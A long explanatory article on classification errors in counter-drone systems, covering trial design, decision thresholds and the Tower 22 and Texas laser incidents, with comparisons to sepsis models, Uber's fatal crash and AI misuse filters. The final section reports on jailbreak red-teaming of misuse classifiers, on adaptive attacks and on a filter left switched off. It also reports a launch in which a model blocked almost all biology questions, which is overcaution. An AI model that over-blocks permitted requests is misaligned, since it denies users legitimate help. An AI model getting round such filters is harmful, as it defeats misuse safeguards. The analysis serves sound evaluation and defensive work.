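Field trial results depend heavily on who writes the test plan. The Government of Canada's *Counter Unmanned Aerial Systems (CUAS) 2024 Test Plan Template*, since updated for 2026, has each company set its own test objectives and request the types and number of drones that a "red team", playing the attackers, will fly against it. This serves the template's stated purpose of making good use of a developer's time on the range, but a company that requests drones it already detects well will get a result that overstates its system's performance. For a 2027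 urban trial, the Government of Canada plans to have several companies test at the same location while a red team flies assorted drones and routes. That should make comparisons fairer, provided the companies can't choose the flights.

### One trial protocol, step by step

COURAGEOUS, an EU-funded project, developed a common method for such trials. CEN, the European standards committee, published the method in *Unmanned aircraft systems* (2024), which is free but not yet an official standard. It covers detection, tracking and identification, but not shooting drones down.

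The organisers first choose one of ten scenarios, such as a prison, an airport, a stadium or a stretch of coast. They draw a monitored area around the sensors and a larger area around that. The system has to raise a lasting alarm for any drone in the monitored area. It may display drones farther out but shouldn't raise an alarm for them, so a system that raises an alarm for everything will do badly.

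The organisers then write a script for each flight, specifying the drone, height, speed, route and whether a pilot or an autopilot controls the drone. In one example for a land border, a DJI Matrice 300 flies between programmed points at a height of 100 metres and a speed of 20 metres a second. The flights can include zigzags, several drones at once or approaches from behind buildings. The protocol lets organisers add things that commonly fool detectors, including a trained falcon, a lawn mower, reflections from water and devices that broadcast fake drone signals. They can also run a test with no intruding drone to measure false alarms.

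Before the flights, the manufacturers install their equipment where it should perform best, as long as it doesn't interfere with anyone else's. Systems that don't transmit can all be tested during the same flights, but radars do transmit, so they have to take turns and may face different weather. The organisers log the wind, rain, visibility, background noise and radio traffic to help explain differences in the results.

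Each drone carries a GPS logger, ideally the same model throughout. The planned route isn't accurate enough to use as ground truth, because wind and the autopilot push the drone off it. All the clocks also have to be synchronised. At 20 metres a second, a one-second error shifts the drone's apparent position by 20 metres, which would make an accurate detector look inaccurate.

During the flights, each system saves its detections and tracks in a common file format. The evaluators look only at this output. They match the tracks to the GPS paths and calculate measures such as position error, the share of the flight that the system tracked, and how many tracks it created for a single drone. They convert each measure to a score between 0 and 1, and the future users can weight the scores by what matters to them.

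When a test combines several scores into a total, the weights can decide which system ranks first. Suppose one system scores 0.9 for detection and 0.5 for tracking, and another scores 0.7 and 0.8. If detection counts for 70% of the total and tracking for 30%, the first system leads by 0.78 to 0.73. If detection counts for 40% and tracking for 60%, the second leads by 0.76 to 0.66. A buyer therefore needs the separate scores as well as the total.

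De Cubber and colleagues count correct and false detections by how long they last. A system that tracks a drone for nine minutes of a ten-minute flight gets 90% credit, even if the missing minute was the one in which guards could still have reacted. To see this problem, a buyer has to check a separate measure of how soon tracking begins.

Two manufacturers could also quote different false alarm rates for identical performance, because the term is used in two ways. CEN defines it as the share of alarms that are false, which is one minus precision. De Cubber and colleagues describe it in the same words, but their formula divides false detections by all the drone-free time. Suppose a trial lasts ten hours and drones are present for one of them. The system correctly tracks them for 54 minutes and follows birds for 6 minutes of the remaining time. The definition in words gives 10% (6 of 60 minutes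 of alarms), and the formula gives 1.1% (6 of 540 drone-free minutes).

### Public method, private results

The project tried out its method in Greece, Belgium and Spain. The Greek trial, in March 2023, simulated an outdoor political rally. The Belgian trial, at a coastal military base that October, simulated a maritime border, and the Spanish trial simulated a land border. Besides the scripted flights, police units flew what De Cubber and colleagues call blind free-flight missions, with more erratic movements. The companies presumably did not know those routes in advance, so this part of the trials was closer to real use.

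*COURAGEOUS* (Borghgraef, Vandewal and De Cubber, 2024) reports that the organisers of the Belgian trial invited manufacturers to take part but did not rank their systems. The trial was meant to test whether the evaluation method worked. De Cubber and colleagues also withhold the performance data because they consider information about equipment protecting critical infrastructure sensitive.

There is a good argument for keeping test results secret. If a published table showed that a detector loses small fixed-wing drones above 300 metres, a smuggler who recognised that detector on a prison roof would know which kind of drone to buy. Manufacturers might also avoid a trial that could embarrass them, and then nobody would learn anything. Secrecy protects less against an army that can send hundreds of drones and see which ones get through.

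It also keeps buyers dependent on manufacturers' figures, which CEN's document describes as not fully reliable or comparable, partly because manufacturers generally don't state the weather in which they tested. The document also says that evaluators report pressure to misrepresent findings more often than any other problem, and outsiders can't check for misrepresentation if they never see the findings.

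Organisers could share full results with vetted buyers and publish less revealing facts, such as the number of independent flights, the margins of error and the spread of scores without company names. De Cubber and colleagues write that the trials confirmed that the method can distinguish between systems. Their article gives neither scores nor flight counts, so readers cannot tell whether the differences could be due to chance.

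## How wrong identifications lead to deaths and mistaken shots

Full trial results would show a buyer how often a detector makes each kind of mistake. The crew using it would still have to decide, for each object, whether to shoot, sound an alarm or do nothing. The right choice depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

### When a shot is worth the risk

Let p be the probability that an object is a hostile drone, C_shot the cost of a mistaken shot, and C_miss the cost of letting a hostile drone through. If the crew shoots, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_shot. If it holds fire, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Shooting is the better choice when

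p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_shot,

which rearranges to

p > C_shot / (C_shot + C_miss).

Suppose a mistaken shot is nine times as bad as a miss, as it might be where smugglers' drones share the sky with medical helicopters. The crew should then shoot only if p is above 9/10. At a base under attack, a miss might be nine times as bad as a mistaken shot, which would lower the threshold to 1/10. The formula assumes that a shot always stops the drone and that somebody can put numbers on the harms, which people will dispute.

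The rule can do a lot of damage when p is wrong. Suppose a classifier learned from data in which half the drones were hostile, and it gives an object a "hostile" score of 0.95. Where the crew uses it, only one drone in 20 is hostile, so the base-rate correction described earlier lowers the probability to 50%. If a crew with a threshold of 0.9 trusts the score, it will shoot at 100 such objects and hit 50 harmless ones, for a loss of 50 × 9 = 450 units, compared with 50 units if it had held fire every time.

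A probability that is too low does similar harm when a miss is worse than a mistaken shot. With a threshold of 0.1, a crew ignores an object that it thinks has a 2% chance of being hostile. If the true chance is 30%, ignoring 100 such objects causes 30 × 9 = 270 units of harm, while shooting at all of them would have caused 70. An error matters only if it moves p across the threshold, so a score of 0.99 that should have been 0.95 doesn't change the decision in either example.

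Each response requires a different level of confidence. Sending people to a bunker by mistake does far less harm than shooting down the wrong aircraft, so a much weaker suspicion can justify an order to take shelter.

### Four minutes at Tower 22

Early on 28 January 2024, an attack drone hit the living quarters at Tower 22, a small US outpost in Jordan near the borders with Syria and Iraq. It killed three Army reservists and wounded more than 70 other people, and the explanation of how this happened changed twice.

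The day after a drone killed US troops in Jordan, two US officials said American personnel had probably mistaken it for one of their own drones returning from a surveillance mission (Kingston, 2024). Officials citing a preliminary report gave a similar account in *Enemy drone that killed US troops in Jordan was mistaken for a US drone* (Associated Press, 2024).

About a week later, Horton, Nakashima and Oakford's *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected* described an initial military assessment that pointed to a different cause. Two officials now thought the drone had flown too low for the base to detect it. The base had electronic systems for disabling a drone or disrupting its course, but no weapon that could shoot one down.

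The Army's investigation does not fully support either account. The Washington Post (2025) obtained a copy of the report, which is more than 4,500 pages long, but the Army withheld over half of it. The newspaper reports the following sequence of events.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Just after 4:00 | The base receives a report that a militia-linked Telegram channel has posted about plans for a drone attack |
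| 5:30 | The watch team follows a US drone at the end of its surveillance flight |
| 5:31 | An unknown object appears on the screen, approaching from the south, while the team and a powerful camera stay on the US drone |
| 5:35 | The attack drone explodes in the living quarters |

In the first account, the crew noticed the attacking drone but mistook it for the returning US drone. According to the investigation, the crew was focused on the US drone and nobody assessed the other object. The militants may have timed the attack to coincide with the US drone's return.

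The second account is harder to reconcile with a radar contact four minutes before the explosion. Low flight might explain why the radar didn't pick up the object sooner, but not why nobody ordered the base to take cover once it had. But the soldiers on watch told investigators they never saw the drone on their screens. They recalled two objects, which they took for birds or considered too far away to be a concern. Because so much of the report is withheld, outsiders can't tell whether either object was the attacking drone.

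Better equipment might have helped. Four months before the attack, Army Central, the command responsible for the region, refused Tower 22 an air-defence system because only one was available and troops in the United States needed it for training. A request for a radar better at detecting drones was also turned down. An airman who served at the base in 2023 told The Intercept (2024) that one of its radars was broken 80% of the time he was there. This is one person's recollection of an earlier period, and a radar did detect something on the morning of the attack.

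No public evidence implicates a learned classifier. The investigation listed as one contributing factor that the radars don't classify whether incoming objects are drones, so the soldiers had to do that themselves. A "drone" label might have caught their attention in time, but a classifier might also have labelled the object "bird". A correct classifier would also have labelled the returning US aircraft "drone".

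The investigators put much of the blame on the operations centre's leaders and crew. An enlisted soldier, not an officer, ran the night shift, and the crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions". The investigators also cited inadequate drills, confusion about who was responsible for what, and exhaustion.

The crew did not need to be sure the object was hostile before ordering people to take cover. Suppose a needless order does 1 unit of harm, mostly in lost sleep for the base's 350 troops, and an attack does 500 units more harm if they are in bed than if they are in bunkers. The crew should then order cover whenever the probability of an attack is above 1/501, or about 0.2%. If one unknown object in 10,000 (0.01%) is an attacker on an ordinary night, the crew should let people sleep. If a warning and a course straight towards the base make an attack 50 times as likely,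 the probability rises to about 0.5%, and the crew should wake everyone.

These numbers are invented, but they show why the same radar contact can deserve a different response after a warning. But if the crew ordered troops to take cover for every passing bird, the troops would soon ignore the orders.

### A balloon and a border drone in Texas

In February 2026, US personnel fired laser weapons at two objects near the Mexican border. In the first incident, near El Paso, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) used a laser borrowed from the Pentagon. Late on 10 February, the FAA announced a ten-day closure of the airspace around the city, but lifted it within hours. Medical evacuation flights had to divert to Las Cruces, about 45 miles away, according to NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026).

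Sources disagree about what the target was and whether the laser hit it. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed a Mexican cartel drone and announced that "the threat has been neutralized". An unnamed US official told NPR that CBP had shot down a suspected cartel drone, but that the object now appeared to have been a mylar party balloon. Two other unnamed officials said the target was harmless, probably a balloon, according to Daily Herald's *US military used a laser to shoot down a Border Protection drone*. Air Force Times (2026) reported that the laser hit nothing. A missed shot at a balloon would fit the last two accounts, but not the claim that CBP shot the object down. Scientific American's *How antidrone lasers work* reported that Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee that oversees aviation, called the details "unclear".

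If the target was a balloon, a person or a system misidentified it, but no public account explains how. The crew may have relied on a classifier's label, a camera image or a radar blip. The public evidence therefore neither shows nor rules out that a learned classifier caused the mistake.

According to Air Force Times' sources, the FAA closed the airspace to protect airliners because CBP had used the laser without coordinating with the agency. The FAA might have done the same if the target had been a real cartel drone, so better target recognition could have saved the balloon without preventing the disruption to flights.

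The second incident happened around Fort Hancock, about 50 miles southeast of El Paso. Soldiers used a laser to bring down a small drone that turned out to belong to CBP. Altman and Newdick (2026), in *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small*, identify the weapon as a LOCUST, made by AeroVironment, and date the incident to Wednesday 25 February, while Air Force Times dates it to the next day. In a newspaper report carried by the Daily Herald, a Pentagon official, citing an initial assessment, said CBP had not notified the Defense Department that it was flying in the area.

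This time the aircraft was correctly identified as a drone, and the mistake was about whose it was. Even a classifier that recognised every drone would not have prevented the error. In a joint statement, the agencies called the aircraft "seemingly threatening" and said it was within military airspace, but did not explain why it seemed threatening.

The three cases involved failures at different stages.

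| | Tower 22 | El Paso | Fort Hancock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Picked up an unknown object about four minutes before impact | No public details | Tracked the drone well enough for a laser to hit it |
| Classifier | The radars didn't classify drones | No public evidence of its role | "Drone" was correct; no public evidence of a software error |
| Operator | Did not assess the object or order cover | Probably took a balloon for a drone | Took a friendly drone for a threat |
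| Coordination | Unclear roles within the watch team | CBP reportedly fired without coordinating with the FAA | CBP reportedly did not announce its flight |

### What officials have established since

Later official statements deal more with coordination than with identification. After a classified briefing, Senator Maria Cantwell wrote to the agencies in March 2026 that their leaders had acknowledged "serious interagency failures and missteps" (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). She also wrote that the laser firings did not appear to have served their purpose of countering specific drone threats (quoted in Unmanned Airspace, 2026). That fits the reports of a balloon and a CBP drone, but it is a senator's judgement, not the result of a technical investigation.

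The agencies disagreed about what coordination the law required, and a letter from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office (2026) sets out both positions. The FAA said the Pentagon had not supplied the data needed for a safety assessment before the El Paso incident. A Pentagon nominee claimed that coordination had gone on for 14 months and that the FAA's approval was unnecessary. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told a closed briefing that "it was not well coordinated". Duckworth asked three inspectors general to investigate both incidents together.

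In June, the Pentagon's inspector general changed the objective of an evaluation begun in April, which now aims to find gaps in how well counter-drone systems work together (DoD OIG, *Reannouncement of the Evaluation of the Military Services' Implementation of Joint Interagency*, 2026). The announcement contains no findings and doesn't mention the Texas incidents. A House committee also adopted amendments calling for a Pentagon report on the El Paso closure, according to *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport closure* (Lopez, 2026). None of these documents establishes what the first laser was fired at or how the crews identified either target.

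The military has continued to use lasers at the border. CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75%* (2026) reports that one laser brought down 11 drones in less than two weeks from 25 August, and that officials described regular coordination with the FAA. Even if all 11 drones were hostile, the rate of mistaken shots could still be as high as 24% at 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for test flights without a miss.

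### Why recognising a drone does not identify an enemy

The threshold for shooting applies to the probability that an object is a hostile drone, but most of the classifiers described so far estimate only the probability that it is a drone, or a particular model of drone. These probabilities can be far apart. Suppose 100 small drones of the same model cross a stretch of border, 80 flown by smugglers and 20 by government agencies. Even if a classifier recognises the model every time, the probability that any given drone is hostile is only 80%. That is below the 90% threshold that applies when a mistaken shot is nine times as bad as a missed hostile drone. More training images won't raise the probability, because the friendly and hostile drones look alike.

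A shared flight log can raise the probability that a drone is hostile above the threshold. If the agencies log 19 of their 20 flights, the crew can rule out those 19. Of the 81 drones left, 80 are hostile, so the probability rises to about 99%. If the agencies log only half their flights, 90 drones are left and the probability is 89%, just short of the threshold.

The log does harm if the crew trusts it too much. Suppose the crew believes that the log covers 95% of friendly flights, but the agencies have stopped updating it. None of the 100 drones matches an entry, so the crew wrongly puts the probability that each is hostile at 99% and shoots them all. Shooting the 20 friendly drones does 20 × 9 = 180 units of harm, while holding fire would have done 80. Something like this may have happened at Fort Hancock, although it isn't clear from the public accounts whether the soldiers checked a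 log or assumed that CBP would have called.

Even a complete government log would omit flights by hobbyists, farmers and others with no reason to report to the military. Identification signals can identify some of these flights. Airliners broadcast their identity and position using a system called ADS-B, and many civilian drones broadcast an identity code. Military aircraft often carry identification friend or foe (IFF) transponders, which answer a coded radio query.

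A valid reply to a coded query is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, though an uncoded broadcast can be faked. Silence is much weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because a friendly drone may have no transponder, a broken one or out-of-date codes. A crew that treats silence as proof of hostility may therefore fire on a friendly drone whose transponder has failed.

Knowing who owns a drone also doesn't tell defenders what it is there to do. A hobbyist's drone over a base may be lost, or its pilot may be photographing the guard posts. In the U.S. Army's *Army lasers blast drones, proving directed-energy weapons are future*, Major General Curtis Taylor, who commands the military's border task force, spoke of "hostile surveillance", a phrase that describes how a drone is used rather than what kind it is. The flight path can mislead defenders about intent. At Tower 22, both the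 attacking drone and the returning US drone were flying towards the base.

Asking another agency is most valuable when p is close to the threshold. At a 9-to-1 ratio and a p of 0.9, shooting and holding fire both have an expected loss of 0.9 units, and at any other p the better choice has a lower expected loss. A phone call that established who owned the drone and why it was flying would avoid nearly all of that loss, if the drone did no harm in the meantime. When p is 0.999, the same call could reduce the expected loss by at most 0.009 units, and the delay might do more harm than that.

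### What human review can catch

People made the decisions at Tower 22 and, as far as public accounts show, in Texas. So requiring a person to approve every shot wouldn't have helped much unless that person knew something the crew didn't.

Suppose software recommends shooting at 100 drones, 20 of them friendly, and a mistaken shot is again nine times as bad as a miss. The table compares three arrangements.

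| | Friendly drones shot down | Hostile drones let through | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 20 | 0 | 180 |
| Reviewer with the same screen as the software | 18 | 4 | 166 |
| Reviewer who can also check flight logs and call other agencies | 2 | 4 | 22 |

The error counts are hypothetical, but the reason they differ applies generally. A reviewer who relies on the same evidence as the software will tend to make the same mistakes, as two networks trained on the same images did in Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments. At Fort Hancock, a second soldier looking at the same drone would probably have had no better idea whose it was, but a call to CBP might have identified the owner. At El Paso, a clear camera image might have been enough for the crew to tell a balloon from a drone, if they had such an image and time to study it.

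These three cases probably make human review look worse than it is. A mistaken shot at a government drone reaches Congress and the newspapers, while an operator who recognises a friendly drone and holds fire may leave no public record. Nobody has published how many mistaken shots people prevented at the border, so the failure rate of human review there is unknown.

Software can also act as a check on the operator. In March 2026, the military and the FAA tested the AMP-HEL, an Army laser system of the same type as the LOCUST, at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. DefenseScoop's *Inside a 'first of its kind' counter-drone laser test in the American desert* (2026) reports that the system shut down while tracking a practice target, and that the testers couldn't at first see why. It had detected a distant aircraft bound for Albuquerque, within about one degree of where the laser was pointing.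 The laser was not firing and couldn't have reached the plane. On the second day, officials flew aircraft behind practice targets to show that ADS-B signals would trigger the shut-off.

This shut-off is a useful safeguard for airliners, but it would not have protected a party balloon, which broadcasts no signal. It would have protected the CBP drone only if the drone had been transmitting a signal the laser was set up to recognise, and the public accounts mention none. The shut-off can also block a justified shot when an airliner is behind an attacking drone, even if the airliner is out of range.

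In the same trial, testers fired the laser for up to eight seconds at a grounded Boeing 767 fuselage from the laser's maximum effective range, and the military reported no structural damage. In April, the FAA (2026) announced that such systems posed no increased risk to the flying public. Both results concern the harm a mistaken shot could do, at least to an airliner, but neither measures how often crews make one.

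Before the trial, a defence official said that the laser would engage only targets that were "clearly known" and "positively identified", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA to test counter-drone laser weapon in New Mexico* (2026). Unlike the soldiers at Fort Hancock, the organisers of a trial on a test range know which drone is the target because they launched it.

Review also takes time, and the reviewer needs the authority to act on the findings. At Tower 22, four minutes might have been enough to wake people and get many of them into bunkers, but nobody gave the order. A base could let any member of the watch team order cover and still require an officer's approval to shoot, since ordering cover requires much less certainty. After the attack, the Army cut the night shift from 12 hours to eight, assigned more leaders to the base and added training. Those changes address fatigue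 and authority, but they don't give the crew a second view of the sky while the camera is following a friendly drone home.

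## The same failures in medicine, driving and AI misuse filters

Hospitals, developers of self-driving cars and AI companies also use classifiers to detect rare and dangerous things. Outsiders know more about the errors of these classifiers than about those of counter-drone systems. Records from these fields show which failures are specific to drone detection and which also occur elsewhere.

### A sepsis alarm at new hospitals

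In 2018, the medical-records company Epic Systems released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's area under the ROC curve was only 0.63, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Epic had reported much better performance.

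Part of the gap came from the labels, because Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes. A researcher quoted in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* considered this definition imprecise, though he didn't think Epic's own analysis was wrong. The model also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

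The model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the model could score well on old records by flagging infections that doctors already suspected, which is no use as a warning. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan count such inputs as a form of data leakage. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), they found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They collected known cases, so the count doesn't show what share of all papers has the problem. When they corrected the errors in research on predicting civil wars, complex models did not perform substantively better than decades-old logistic regression.

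Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. It combines many decision trees and learns from a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can retrain it on local records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems that had all retrained the model. They set each site's threshold to detect 60% of sepsis cases.

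| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-alarm rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

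The new version beat the old one, which ran silently alongside it, at every site. The old version had areas under the curve between 0.65 and 0.84 and precision between 7% and 14%. But results depended heavily on the hospital. Michigan's base rate was more than twice MetroHealth's, but its precision was lower because its false-alarm rate was about four times as high. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have detected fewer than 60% of its cases, much as a thermal detector with a fixed threshold missed drones when the camera changed.

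The bottom row of the table makes the detection rate look worse. The model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the group left out patients who developed sepsis before it could give one. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. Detecting 60% of the other 70% means detecting 42% of the total. A drone classifier's test score has the same gap when it omits drones the radar never tracked.

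Missing labels are a problem here too. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff ordered cultures and gave antibiotics, so a case that everyone missed isn't counted as a miss. An alarm can also prompt staff to take those steps, which helps create the label that confirms the alarm. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed close to their historical level after the switch, which suggests that the new version didn't add much to this effect, though the old version's alarms might already have been causing it.

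*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem because the model ran without showing staff its scores. The study tested the version without local retraining on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. Counting each patient once gave an area under the curve of 0.86 and about six false alerts per true alert, while counting each prediction separately gave 0.62 and 24 false alerts per true alert.

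The first method uses each patient's highest score. For patients who developed sepsis, this is the highest score from the eight hours beforehand, so any earlier false alarms are ignored. For the others, it is the highest score from the whole stay, but their median stay was under five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. The radar classifier's detection rate likewise depended on whether each update or each flight counted as one input.

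Silencing the model for eight hours after each alert, a common way to spare staff repeated alerts, lowered the area under the ROC curve to 0.53, barely better than chance. Tuttle and colleagues think that early false alarms suppressed later, correct ones. Merging a drone detector's alarms could also suppress correct ones if the software treats a new drone as part of an earlier event.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's other tools also performed worse and less consistently in use than the company had reported.

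### A pedestrian the software kept reclassifying

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed how the software had interpreted her.

| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
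| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Still or along the next lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her throughout, but each time the software changed her category, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go. A drone tracker that loses a drone and gives it a new track number has a similar weakness.

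The software had a category for pedestrians but never applied it to her. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software also had an "unknown" category, like the one open-set recognition tries to provide, but it treated unknown objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. Rejecting an unfamiliar input therefore helps only if the system then responds with more caution.

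A correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact might have let the car stop in time. The car was then about 50 metres away, travelling at 45 miles an hour. The software could increase braking by 5 metres per second squared each second, up to a limit of 7, so by a rough calculation the car needed about 42 metres to stop.

Uber's software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then, by design, suppressed braking for one second. Uber told investigators it had added this delay because false alarms might cause extreme manoeuvres. The worry was reasonable, since other drivers had run into the back of its test cars 25 times in the previous year and a half, although the NTSB doesn't say that unnecessary braking caused those crashes. But the car covered about 19 metres during that second. A drone detector that waits for several positive results in a row also loses time, but a car has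 much less time to spare. The software was also not designed to brake as hard as it could when braking could only reduce the force of a collision, not prevent it.

Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. Volvo, which built the car, simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements and found that the factory system would have avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

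The human operator who was supposed to catch what the software missed was streaming a television show on her phone, and she was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. It is hard for a person in a car or at a radar screen to keep watching for an event that almost never happens.

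Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its category changes. Fortune (2019) reported that the company told investigators the new version would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before impact. That shows the repair works on the case that prompted it, but engineers can fix a known failure without making the software any better at handling other unusual crossings.

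### Filters with people trying to beat them

AI companies use classifiers to block people from getting a language model's help with weapons or hacking. Most users want neither, so base rates are low. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with one of its models would violate its harassment policy. A filter with a false-alarm rate of 0.05% would raise about 50 false alarms over those 100,000 turns, so even if it caught every violation, only about 15% of its alarms would be correct. Requests for help with weapons are presumably even rarer.

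*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic filter for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A small classifier that reads the language model's internal activity checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger one. In a month-long background trial on customer traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. An earlier Anthropic study had reported 0.38%, but an updated version of the older system flagged 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the new design. The new filter's main benefit was its lower computing use, about a fortieth of that of an intermediate design.

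In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of misses when they set thresholds for detecting hacking requests. They also found a severe distribution shift when inputs were much longer than those in training.

| Classifier | Short harmful inputs missed | Long harmful inputs missed |
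|---|---|---|
| Standard design, trained on short inputs | 10% | 88% |
| Same design, also trained on long inputs | 9% | 1% |
| New design, trained on short inputs | 9% | 3% |

Training the misuse filter on long inputs solved the problem but cost 22 times as much. The new design did nearly as well without training on long inputs. A long text still contains the harmful words somewhere, and the new design uses the strongest signal from any short stretch instead of averaging over the whole text. For the thermal drone detectors, changing the network mattered much less than changing the footage, because no network can recover the missing contrast when a drone appears at the same temperature as the wall behind it.

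In November 2026, the AI company Reflection AI reported detecting 93.1% of harmful segments in conversations about hacking (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*). The threshold was set to flag at most 5% of a deliberately difficult set of harmless conversations, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic may be much lower. The test also left out segments whose labels couldn't be settled, which are probably among the hardest to classify.

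None of these rates measures performance against an opponent who keeps adapting. In a replay of recorded attacks on Reflection's language model, its filter cut the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, but the recorded attackers could not respond to the filter. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack the filter directly for an estimated 1,736 hours. In about 198,000 attempts, the attackers found one serious weakness, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts against the previous generation. That is encouraging but not conclusive, because at the old rate, 198,000 attempts would have revealed three to four weaknesses on average, and one or none about 12% of the time.

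The testers found no universal jailbreak, meaning a method of getting detailed answers to a full set of prohibited questions. Participants in the company's bounty programme hadn't found one for an earlier two-stage version either, but experts outside the programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools. A clean result therefore depends on who is testing, as it did when companies could request the drones for their own trial.

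AI companies can update their filters fairly quickly because they can generate training examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains how Anthropic writes rules for harmful and permitted content and uses them to produce synthetic conversations. When a threat changes, engineers can revise the rules and retrain the filter. An engineer working on drone detection can render images of a new aircraft, but still has to find out what it looks or sounds like.

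Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes such an update. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then spent several weeks rewriting the rules and retraining the classifier. This cut the number of biology requests that triggered the classifier by about 85%. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally catches harmful requests, but gives no miss rate. For the later Fable 5.1, it chose a wider safety margin for hacking because the model was more capable. In terms of the shooting rule, a miss could do more harm, so the threshold for blocking fell.

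A filter can also fail because it is switched off. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant for internal use disabled blocking and logging on Anthropic's platforms for human feedback from May 2025 to April 2026, while roughly 50,000 people had access. No alarms appeared, and there was no record of the ones that should have, so the failure was silent even though the classifier had made no mistake.

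Unlike most radar operators, Anthropic could review its old records. One of its language models reread every message that people had sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate tests, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. How reassuring this is depends on how many harmful transcripts the model missed, but reviewers can at least check a sample of the old text.

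### Where the comparison breaks down

| | Drone detector | Sepsis model | Self-driving car | Misuse filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of shift | New sites, weather, sensors and drones | New hospitals, patients and treatment habits | Unusual road users and behaviour | New topics, input lengths and language models |
| Opponent | Often | Rarely | Rarely | Often |
| Delay before misses become known | Minutes to never | Hours to days, or never if nobody treats the patient | None after a collision; near misses may need a search of the logs | Days to never, though stored text allows later searches |
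| Ability to withhold a decision | For seconds or minutes, while a camera checks | Often for hours, while staff examine the patient | For a second or two, ideally while slowing down | Yes, by asking a larger classifier or using a weaker model |
| Cost of a miss | From none to many deaths | Late treatment, possibly death | Injury or death | From none to a catastrophe |
| Cost of a false alarm | A wasted check, a closed runway or a mistaken shot | Staff time and perhaps unnecessary treatment | Sudden braking and perhaps a crash | A refused or weaker answer |

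Low precision does less damage when people can easily defer a decision. A nurse can examine six patients to find one with sepsis, and Fable 5 can pass a doubtful biology question to a less capable model, but shooting down six aircraft to stop one hostile drone would be unacceptable. A precision of 15% may therefore be tolerable for one system and disastrous for another, so a buyer can't apply one field's acceptable error rate to another.

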